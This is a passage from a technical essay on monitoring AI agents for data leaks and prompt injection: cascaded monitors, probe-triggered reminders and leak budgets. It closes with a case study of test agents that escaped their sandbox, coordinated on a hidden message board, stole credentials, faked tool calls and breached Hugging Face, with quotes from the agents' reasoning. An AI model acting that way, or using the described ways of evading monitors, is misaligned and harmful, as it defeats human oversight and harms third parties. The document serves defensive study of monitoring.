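| Remind the agent of the rule and a permitted route | The stronger monitor connects the idea with private data, or a probe detects a likely injection | The agent takes the permitted route, or a few turns pass without an alarm |
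| Ask for the recipient and purpose | The agent starts to plan a transfer, or returns to the idea after a reminder | An answer that matches the company's records |
| Narrow the agent's permissions | The answer is missing or doesn't match, or the agent has read a likely injection while it has access to private data | The agent no longer has access to the data, or someone approves the recipient |
| Hold the action for a person | A specific transfer that no fixed rule can settle | The person's decision |

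Almost any alarm justifies keeping a fuller log, because logging doesn't disturb the agent. The log should contain the reasoning, the arguments of every tool call and, if the company runs the model itself, some activations. At two bytes per number, saving one list of activations per step for Qwen-2.5 7B takes about 1.4 megabytes over a 200-step job. Saving every layer for every token would take about 200 megabytes per 1,000 tokens. The log will contain customers' details, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the original file.

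A reminder should include a way to finish the job. The agents in Glow's cases published screenshots because GitHub's image upload didn't work from a command line, and telling them not to publish would have left them with the same problem. In the customer-records job, the reminder could be: "This file contains personal data. Outside services need approval. You can build the table with the local script." A reader commenting on OpenAI's account of monitoring its coding agents suggested a more general instruction that when an agent meets a barrier that looks deliberate, it should consider whether there is a good reason for it and, if it can't find one, ask the user before working around it.

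Asking the agent for a recipient and purpose turns a vague idea into a claim the company can check. If the agent names a formatting service, the system can look it up in the list of suppliers. If the agent names one address and then tries to upload to another, the mismatch is behavioural evidence, much stronger than the original sentence. The agent should be asked for facts rather than predictions of its own behaviour, since Sinha's small model was poor at forecasting its own compliance. The reasoning that accompanies the answer may also help, because *Monitoring Monitorability* found that follow-up questions gave monitors better evidence.

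The agent's answer can still be wrong. An agent that mistakenly believes the formatter belongs to the company will say so, and an injected agent may repeat the attacker's cover story. Ideally, agents would report a problem before anyone asked. *Do AI models want to be monitored* treats it as an open question whether models tend to flag their own misbehaviour before they act, and proposes a way to measure this.

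Narrowing permissions protects the data even if the agent ignores the reminder and gives a false answer. The system could disable outside uploads while the agent has access to the customer file, but still let it email the manager. This temporarily removes the outside channel from Willison's dangerous combination. Sinha likewise presents activation monitoring as an addition to giving agents as few permissions as possible, not a replacement for it. The agent needs to know about the restriction, or it may treat a failed upload as a technical fault and look for another route.

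Restrictions have to expire because false alarms build up over a long job. If every alarm led to a restriction that lasted until the job ended, most long jobs would finish under restriction. Repeated alarms from one monitor also shouldn't automatically lead to a stronger response, since ten alarms about the same column of account numbers may be one mistake repeated ten times. A plan that names an unapproved recipient, however, is new evidence.

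### Cascades

A cascade runs a monitor that needs little compute on everything, and one that needs more on the cases the first can't settle. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's activation monitors, traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. That system's simple first stage rejected most of the image, so the heavier computation ran only on the few areas that might contain the object.

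*StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on rogue agents, gives enough figures to work through the savings. Its first stage searches each step for fixed text patterns, at almost no cost. If the resulting confidence score is at least 0.80 or at most 0.40, the first stage issues the verdict. Otherwise the step goes to a language model, at a cost of $0.0003. The first stage settled 74.2% of steps, so the language model had to read the other 25.8%:

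cost per million steps = 1,000,000 × 0.258 × $0.0003 = $77.40

Sending every step to the language model would cost $300. The saving from sending only the steps that need it hardly depends on how common attacks are. When the share of rogue cases rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps that needed the language model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

The saving does not show how many attempts the cascade detects. If the first stage passes 95% of real attempts to the second, and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90% of them overall. A sentence such as "maybe an online formatter could take the file?" contains no password or suspicious command, so a pattern search might clear it without passing it to the language model. A probe can respond to meaning as well as wording, which makes it a better candidate for the first stage.

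McKenzie and colleagues tested this arrangement with their high-stakes probe. Adding the probe typically matched a language-model monitor's performance with a half to a third of the compute. The combination also outperformed either monitor alone, except when the second stage was Llama-3.3-70B, which used the most compute of those they tried. Because the second stage corrects many of the probe's mistakes, the probe can use a threshold so low that it raises far more false alarms than would be acceptable if each one stopped the agent.

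OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade for the company's own agents. Activation probes run first, then a model reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows. People respond last. Google and Anthropic have also built cascades that begin with probes, but *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, notes that both target misuse by people. They don't address an agent that acts badly on its own, or a model that learns to evade probes during training.

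Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, take too much compute to run on every token, so they fit better in the later stages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found invented details in these descriptions, which is a reason not to act on one alone. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) nevertheless considers it increasingly urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that depend on the text may miss more.

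OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places monitoring alongside alignment training, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. A company whose agent handles customer data needs a similar combination, because even a long cascade of monitors can miss a leak if the first stage doesn't flag it.

### A reminder triggered by a probe

The best evidence for guiding an agent comes from the defence that Dong and colleagues built on their exposure probe. Before each turn, the probe scores the chance that the latest tool result contains an injected instruction. If the score exceeds 0.5, the system writes a short passage about resisting injections at the start of the agent's reasoning, and the agent continues from there. The system does the same for the next three turns, in case the attack takes effect later.

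Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often recognised a risk without responding to it properly. The added passage addresses this by connecting the recognition to the next action. It also suits the probe, because an agent that has read a hostile instruction can use the reminder whether or not it was going to obey.

The researchers tested six models on difficult banking and travel tasks from AgentDojo, with applications absent from the probe's training. Each model and method had 3,408 attacked runs and 291 clean ones. Each table cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of clean tasks that the agent completed.

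| Model | No defence | Reminder in every tool result | Added reasoning at every turn | Added reasoning when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 / 65.6 | 18.2 / 68.0 | 3.6 / 54.3 | 2.9 / 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 / 50.7 | 8.5 / 47.9 | 2.3 / 29.2 | 3.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 / 93.8 | 7.6 / 90.7 | 2.7 / 82.6 | 3.0 / 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 / 92.4 | 0.1 / 89.0 | 0.0 / 82.4 | 0.0 / 89.7 |
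| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0 / 70.6 | 15.0 / 66.3 | 7.0 / 56.0 | 7.0 / 66.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9 / 91.4 | 0.0 / 93.5 | 0.0 / 91.1 | 0.0 / 91.8 |

The triggered version stopped nearly as many attacks as the version that ran at every turn, and sometimes more, while doing much less damage to ordinary work. Adding the passage at every turn reduced clean-task completion by 10 to 21.5 percentage points for five of the six models, so needless guidance can disrupt work even though it never blocks anything. With the probe as the trigger, the largest drop was 5.6 points.

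On the two largest models, a plain reminder in every tool result did almost as well as the triggered version, without needing a probe. It reduced successful attacks to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B and to zero on Gemma-4-31B, with about the same clean-task completion. With 291 clean runs, a difference of two or three points in completion may be chance. An operator should try the plain reminder first and add a probe if attacks still succeed. The reminder may also be the only choice for a company that rents a closed model, since the company may not be able to write the start of the model's reasoning.

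The probe also detected different things in different models. Dong and colleagues compared its scores with how strongly each model favoured various statements about its situation. For Qwen3-8B, the scores best matched a statement that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. For the three models that resisted attacks best, the closest match was a statement about the influence of injected instructions on what the model was about to do. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match for any model. This pattern comes from only eight models, but it gives some support to reminders that mention the next action as well as the presence of a threat.

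These results concern instructions from an attacker. An agent that thinks of using the formatter without an attacker's suggestion hasn't read a hostile instruction, so there is no reason to expect this probe to fire, and a passage about resisting injections would be irrelevant. The customer-records reminder would need its own trigger and its own test, including a count of the legitimate transfers it discouraged.

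### Stopping a run early

Sometimes an operator will want to end a run before it reaches the risky action. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to end runs early while limiting how many good runs it stops. The monitor was built to save computing power, and it predicts that an agent will fail its task, not that it will leak data.

A probe scores the agent's activations after each of the first six rounds, and the system stops the run if the score exceeds that round's threshold. The operator chooses a floor, such as 90%, for the share of eventually successful runs that must pass all six checks. A separate limit on each check would not be enough, because two checks that each reject 2% of these runs could together reject anywhere from 2% to 4%, depending on how many runs both reject.

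Ruan and colleagues therefore divided the permitted losses among the rounds. They tried 46,656 combinations on a separate set of runs and chose the one that saved the most computation while keeping survival at least two percentage points above the floor. If no combination met that condition, the system stopped nothing.

With a 90% floor, the method saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of the text the agents would have generated, depending on the model and the task. The highest saving was for Qwen-2.5 7B on a crafting game. Raising the floor to 95% reduced that saving to 45.0%. Using the same limit at every round saved at most 8.3%, because it used up permitted losses on rounds where little information was available to the probe.

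The probe was useful earlier than a behaviour-based monitor, which was barely better than chance after the first round. But that monitor used only simple features, such as the agent's output length and the number of error messages. It didn't read the text, so the result doesn't conflict with Sinha's finding that a text classifier can match a probe.

An operator can also certify the floor on new runs after fixing the thresholds. With n successful runs and 95% confidence, the highest floor that the test can certify is:

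highest floor = 0.05^(1/n)

This gives a floor of 95% for 59 runs, which is also the minimum number of runs that Gao calculated for a false-alarm limit of 5%. A floor of 98% takes at least 149 runs, and 99% takes at least 299. These minimums are enough only if the monitor stops none of the successful runs in the test.

For exfiltration, the floor would be the minimum share of harmless runs allowed to continue. A 90% floor would be far too low for most companies, since it would allow up to 100 of every 1,000 harmless runs to be stopped. A 99% floor would still allow up to 10. The 299 harmless runs needed for a 99% floor are easy to collect, but real leaks to train the probe on are much harder to find.

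Another drawback is that the method stops nothing if the probe is weak or there are too few runs. When the aim is to save computation, the only harm is some wasted text. A leak monitor, however, would let every leak through, so the company would also need a check on the upload itself.

### A budget for slow leaks

An attacker can extract a secret gradually, for example by getting the agent to reveal one character of a password per turn. Each reply may look harmless. Chauhan and Revankar's system therefore keeps a running estimate, in bits, of how much information about the secret has leaked. Each leaked bit halves the number of possibilities the attacker has to try. When the total reaches 90% of a set budget, the system removes the most revealing parts of the reply, and at 100% it blocks the reply.

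To score a reply, a small trained model compares it with the real secret and 16 decoys, and divides its confidence among the 17. The score depends on the share q that the real secret receives:

estimated leak = log₂(17 × q)

If the reply reveals nothing, each candidate should get 1/17 of the confidence, and the score is zero. If the real secret gets a quarter of the confidence, the score is about 2.1 bits. If the real secret gets all the confidence, the score is about 4.1 bits, the maximum for one turn.

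The researchers tested a 10-bit budget on 50 invented conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract part of a credential. The system detected 90% of them, typically around the ninth turn, with no false blocks. Llama Guard, which checked each turn separately, detected 12%. In the conversations the budget missed, the attempts came early and the conversation ended before the total was high enough to trigger detection. With only 50 conversations, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%.

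Chauhan and Revankar's method estimates only a lower bound on the leak, so they don't call the budget a guarantee. Suppose each character of a password is equally likely to be any of 64 symbols, so that revealing one leaks six bits. Revealing one character per turn leaks 12 bits in two turns, which is over budget. But the system can record at most 8.2 bits for those turns, which is below the nine bits at which it starts to remove text.

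An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the company keeps a record across sessions. The prototype reads replies, not the arguments of tool calls, so it would miss an upload of the customer file. A budget would be more useful if someone were asking the agent about one customer at a time, but it would need a different scoring model, trained on the kinds of information in the customer records.

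### How much a reviewer can handle

At a base rate of one attempt in 10,000, the monitor with a 99% detection rate and a 1.5% false-alarm rate raises about 15,100 alarms per million actions, of which 99 are correct. A person who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 500 hours to review them all, or about five hours for each real attempt found.

A second monitor could greatly reduce the review time. The second stage of Claude Code's auto mode removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and kept about 96% of its correct ones. A second monitor that did equally well here would leave about 800 alarms, 95 of them correct, and reviewing them would take 27 hours. This estimate may be optimistic, because auto mode's second stage mostly corrected mistakes caused by the first stage's speed, and a probe's mistakes might be harder to spot.

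Precision would still be only about 12%. By Axelsson's account, that is low enough for most operators to lose faith in the alarms. It is also low enough to cause the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw. The company should therefore reserve human review for specific transfers that a rule can't settle, and let the agent or another monitor handle vague sentences.

The company can also measure how attentive its reviewers are by adding staged leaks to the queue and counting how many they refuse. In the earlier example, where a leak cost $100,000, holding an action was better than blocking it only if reviewers caught at least 86% of leaks. If they caught 35 of 50 staged leaks, or 70%, the company would do better to block these transfers until it had reduced the number of alarms.

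### Keeping the warning signs visible

Training an agent with a penalty whenever its reasoning sets off an alarm can remove the warning signs without changing the behaviour. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a neat table and loses 0.5 points if a monitor flags its reasoning. It can avoid the penalty by leaving the suspicious reasoning unwritten while still taking the same actions.

| What the agent does | Does it write about an outside formatter? | Reward |
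|---|---|---|
| Uploads the file | Yes | 0.5 |
| Uploads the file | No | 1 |
| Uses a local script | Yes, then rejects the idea | 0.5 |
| Uses a local script | No | 1 |

Training reinforces whatever behaviour is rewarded most, so here the agent learns not to write about formatters but gets no reason to prefer the local script. Training also discourages careful agents from writing down their second thoughts, and writing those down may be what leads them to choose the script. When Baker and colleagues penalised a coding agent's reasoning during training, the agent similarly learned to hide its intent while continuing to cheat.

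Filtering training data with the monitor can create the same pressure as a penalty. If a developer trains the next model only on runs that the monitor didn't flag, the new model learns from examples with few suspicious sentences, including some where the monitor missed a leak. Penalising the upload itself is safer, because the reward then depends on what the agent did. OpenAI says it aims to monitor its agents without giving them an incentive to obscure their reasoning or evade the monitors.

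Reminders and holds don't change the model's weights, so they create much less of this pressure. But they reveal to the agent that it is being monitored. In OpenAI's tests, telling models about monitoring slightly increased their control over what they wrote. An agent that keeps notes between jobs might also record that mentioning formatters causes delays. The reminder in the customer-records job should therefore state the rule about personal data without quoting the sentence that triggered the reminder.

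Some researchers think training on the reasoning may still be worthwhile. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives the example of process supervision, which rewards a model for good steps and not just a good result, and which might make models safer even if their reasoning became harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider the effect on monitoring when they make such choices. Most companies that use agents don't train them, but one that fine-tunes a model on its own records should keep the monitor's scores out of both the rewards and the selection of examples.

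## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI and outside investigators later published parts of the agents' reasoning and messages, with enough dates to compare what the agents wrote with what they did. These records make it possible to examine which signs of a real leak came early enough to help and what response each would have justified.

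### What the agents were doing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a security test in which a model has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. They could install software only through an internal package store. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to reach the internet through this store and to leave notes for each other in it.

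The fullest account of the agents' reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

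Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and stopped.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The breach resembles the published screenshots that Glow found in that respect. But the agents behind the screenshots seem not to have considered security, whereas the agents in the breach often wrote that the attack was outside their task. In the transcripts that METR checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was allowed.

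### Reasoning, harm and alerts by date

| Date | Sign | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training writes, "Could communicate by uploading note" | It leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July 5 incident remain unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A security alert reports scanning of the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
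| July 5 | An alert follows the collapse of the overloaded package store | OpenAI rebuilds the store, which wipes the board, and resumes testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents ask each other for help on a new board | Agents regain internet access |
| July 10 | "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH! All prefixed valid, multiple accounts, write tokens!" | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face credentials |
| July 11 | An agent asks the others to wait while it prepares a "safe_exfil" | Confidential data leaves Hugging Face from 04:38 UTC, and agents later run commands on its servers |
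| July 12 | Agents share private records on the board | Agents download private datasets and code |
| July 13 | Some agents notice that their credentials no longer work | Hugging Face has locked them out |
| July 19 | A security alert reports unusual account activity at OpenAI | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and OpenAI starts stopping the tests |

The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and helped end a separate attack on them. It came too late to protect Hugging Face, since confidential data had first left the company eight days earlier and Hugging Face had locked the agents out six days earlier. OpenAI connected the two incidents only on July 20, when its staff found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

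The June 27 alert was much better timed, coming two weeks before the breach. It was correct, and the people who received it learned that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the wider network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed signs of this kind and failed to act on them. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have given the responders more detail, but they already knew that the agents had done things the test did not permit. OpenAI has since said that it is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

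### From a doubt about permission to a plan to take data

The table orders five fragments by how definite a plan each shows to take an outsider's data. The second is METR's paraphrase, because OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

| Fragment | What it leaves open | What it would have justified |
|---|---|---|
| "We exfiltrated package, but allowed?" | Whether the agent had permission | A hold on the finished work |
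| Would this powerful method be ethical and within the task? | Whether the agent will use it | A warning |
| "All prefixed valid, multiple accounts, write tokens!" | What the agents will do with the credentials | A block on using them |
| "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token" | Very little | A block |
| "I_prepare_safe_exfil" | When the transfer will start | A block, and an end to the connected runs |

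The "exfiltrated" fragment comes from a separate training task, in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, which it copied into its answer. OpenAI describes the doubt as coming before the action, although the agent wrote in the past tense. A keyword search would flag "exfiltrated", but the agent only moved the program from one part of the test setup to another.

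A hold would have delayed only one training example while a reviewer compared the answer with the original program. Instead, the copied answer earned a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Any penalty should have been for the copying, not for the sentence.

An agent that asks whether a method is ethical and within its task has not yet decided to use it, so a reminder of the task's limits might be enough to stop it. But many of these agents had impossible tasks, and a reminder that only ruled out cheating would have left them with nothing to do. They would also have needed to know that they could report the task as broken and stop. OpenAI now trains its models to do this.

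By July 10, the agents had working credentials that belonged to strangers. The test did not require them, so an operator could have blocked their use without knowing what the agents planned. An agent shared the credentials about 19 hours before the first data left Hugging Face, so blocking them then could have prevented the leak, at least by this route.

In the fragment about the leaked token, the agent goes on to call its actions "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". The sentence names the target and the method and describes an attack already under way, even though these hedges make the agent sound undecided. The agent was unsure whether it had permission, which the operator could settle immediately. Much more is uncertain when an agent wonders about an online formatter.

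The most explicit plan, in the "safe_exfil" message, came late. OpenAI gives no time for the message but places it after the agent had gained control of Hugging Face servers. METR dates that takeover to around 16:00 on July 11 and reports that the same agent stopped running around 01:30 the next morning, so the message must fall between those times. By then, Hugging Face had been losing confidential data for at least 11 hours. An operator who waited for a message this clear would have been too late to prevent the first leak but might have prevented some of the larger downloads on July 12.

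One agent's reasoning also shows that an agent can state an objection and abandon it soon afterwards. The agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A monitor that cleared the agent after reading its objection would have been wrong within minutes. A hold would have worked better, provided that only a person outside the message board could release it.

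### Alarming words from agents that declined

Some agents read about the attack and stayed out of it. In METR's paraphrase, one agent worked out that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes a similar refusal: "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

These passages contain as many alarming words as those from agents that took part. One participant wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search for words like "hacking" or "malicious" would flag the agents that refused and might miss this one. A monitor that read each passage to the end could distinguish the agents that refused from those that took part, because the agents stated their decisions in the last few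 words.

Of the 533 agents that were on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part in the attack. METR found that agents' ethical concerns seldom limited what they did. If OpenAI had ended all 533 runs, it would have cut short the tests of at most about 53 agents that were not going to take part, a small loss compared with a breach of another company.

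The 90% figure doesn't apply to an office agent that wonders about a formatting website. Investigators selected these transcripts because the agents had used a forbidden message board during a known attack, so almost any alarm about them would have been correct.

An agent that objected to one act might still take part in others. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. The agent that vetoed it had also found the Hugging Face credentials and developed the first method of extracting data with them. A monitor that counted the veto as evidence of general good conduct would have rated one of the most important participants as trustworthy.

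The agents were also no substitute for a monitor. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. One said that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no easy way to report anything. Operators who want agents to report each other should at least give them a way to do so.

### Which monitors were running

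In July, OpenAI was already using reasoning monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came from conventional monitoring of OpenAI's computer systems.

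The tests also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers, partly because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability. A filter that refused dangerous security work would have distorted that measurement, but this doesn't explain why there was no reasoning monitor, which could have alerted staff without affecting the results.

After the breach, OpenAI tested how much its customer safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could reduce its tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Those instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds, so the result suggests that guidance can prevent a lot of harm without any need to detect intent, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the instructions alone. OpenAI also tested its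 auto-review system, which has a second model check tool calls before they run if they need extra permissions. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

### What the later review of reasoning found

OpenAI then reviewed millions of past runs using reasoning monitors that also checked actions and final outputs. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their test environment for hidden files and ways around its limits. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, in which agents shared data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

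These trends suggest that uncertain alarms can also be useful in aggregate. A single passage in which an agent probes its environment might not justify stopping anything, but a rising rate of such passages across thousands of runs gives a developer good reason to pause training and investigate. If the same monitor scored the whole training run, a steady rate of false alarms would not by itself produce a rise.

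The review is weaker evidence that a monitor would have recognised the behaviour at the time. OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitor's detection rate for the kinds of behaviour in the incident. This was sensible for finding out how common that behaviour had been. But a monitor's results on a past attack that it was adjusted to detect will overstate how well it would detect a new one.

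The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring system, if it had been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate with this claim, and METR did not check the claim, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its agreed scope.

The claim is plausible, though, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR searched for evidence that agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The records of their actions were less reliable, because in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had faked some tool calls, for example by making it look as though one command had run when another had. All the cases METR found were small tests. Still, a monitor that read only actions would have received false records in those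 places, even though the agents' reasoning described what they were doing.

The transcripts in METR's investigation were so long that the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them, and the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second analysis, Sol partly excused the agent because other agents had approved the change. Reasoning monitors in the earlier sabotage experiments made a similar mistake when they took an agent's openness as a sign that it had permission.

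### What earlier action could have prevented

The value of OpenAI's promised early alert depends on what counts as the breach. If the breach means the first loss of data, at 04:38 on July 11, the alert would have come before the agents found the Hugging Face credentials. If it means the first commands on Hugging Face's servers that afternoon, the alert might have come after the agents had shared the credentials, but still before any data left. In either case, OpenAI would have had time to stop the tests and protect Hugging Face. It might not have had time to stop the agents from taking over another organisation's application on the cloud service Modal on July 9.

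All of this assumes that people would have acted on the alert, which they did not do on June 27. OpenAI has therefore changed the response as well as the monitoring:

- Reasoning monitors now have to cover every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
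- OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

The 30-minute rule comes close to blocking on suspicion, and it makes sense here because pausing a test by mistake does so little harm. The same rule would be much harder to justify for a company whose agents trigger thousands of alerts about ordinary files.

More monitoring is also expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is absorbing the cost instead of charging customers. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* lists activation classifiers among the new safeguards, along with expanded monitoring of reasoning. The published fragments from the incident are all text, so they can't show whether a probe would have raised an alarm earlier.

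### Limits that did not depend on intent

Firm limits on network access and credentials could have stopped the breach whatever the agents were thinking. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the package store did, and the agents could make it send requests for them. In May, many agents shared one set of credentials for the store and used it to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. Giving each agent a separate store with no internet connection would have removed both the message board and the agents' route to the internet.

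OpenAI's repairs in early July were narrower. It removed the shared credentials and blocked the paths that agents had used, but the rebuilt package store could still reach the internet. OpenAI records three failed attempts to get out through the store on July 6. About 35 hours after the last one, an agent succeeded by a different route. OpenAI did not block all outside connections from these sandboxes until after July 20, and it then removed the package store from them.

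Limits on credentials would have helped less on their own. The 14 Hugging Face credentials were already in a dataset that anyone could download, and OpenAI could not cancel them. It could only have stopped its agents from using them by keeping the agents off the internet.

Even well-designed limits can fail against agents this capable, which repeatedly found previously unknown flaws. The agents that faked tool calls did so by breaking out of their containers and interfering with the software that ran their commands. They could have tampered with an enforcement rule in that software too, so such checks have to run somewhere the agent can't reach. OpenAI now puts high-risk code behind two separate layers of network isolation in case one fails.

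Monitoring helps when a limit fails, but the agents moved faster than a human review. They obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11, and by 05:04 they had posted its credentials on the message board for others to use. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, then gives them up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even if the first theft had triggered that process, the review could have ended about half an hour after the credentials were posted. A severe alarm should therefore cut off the agents' network access immediately, and staff can restore it if the alarm was false.
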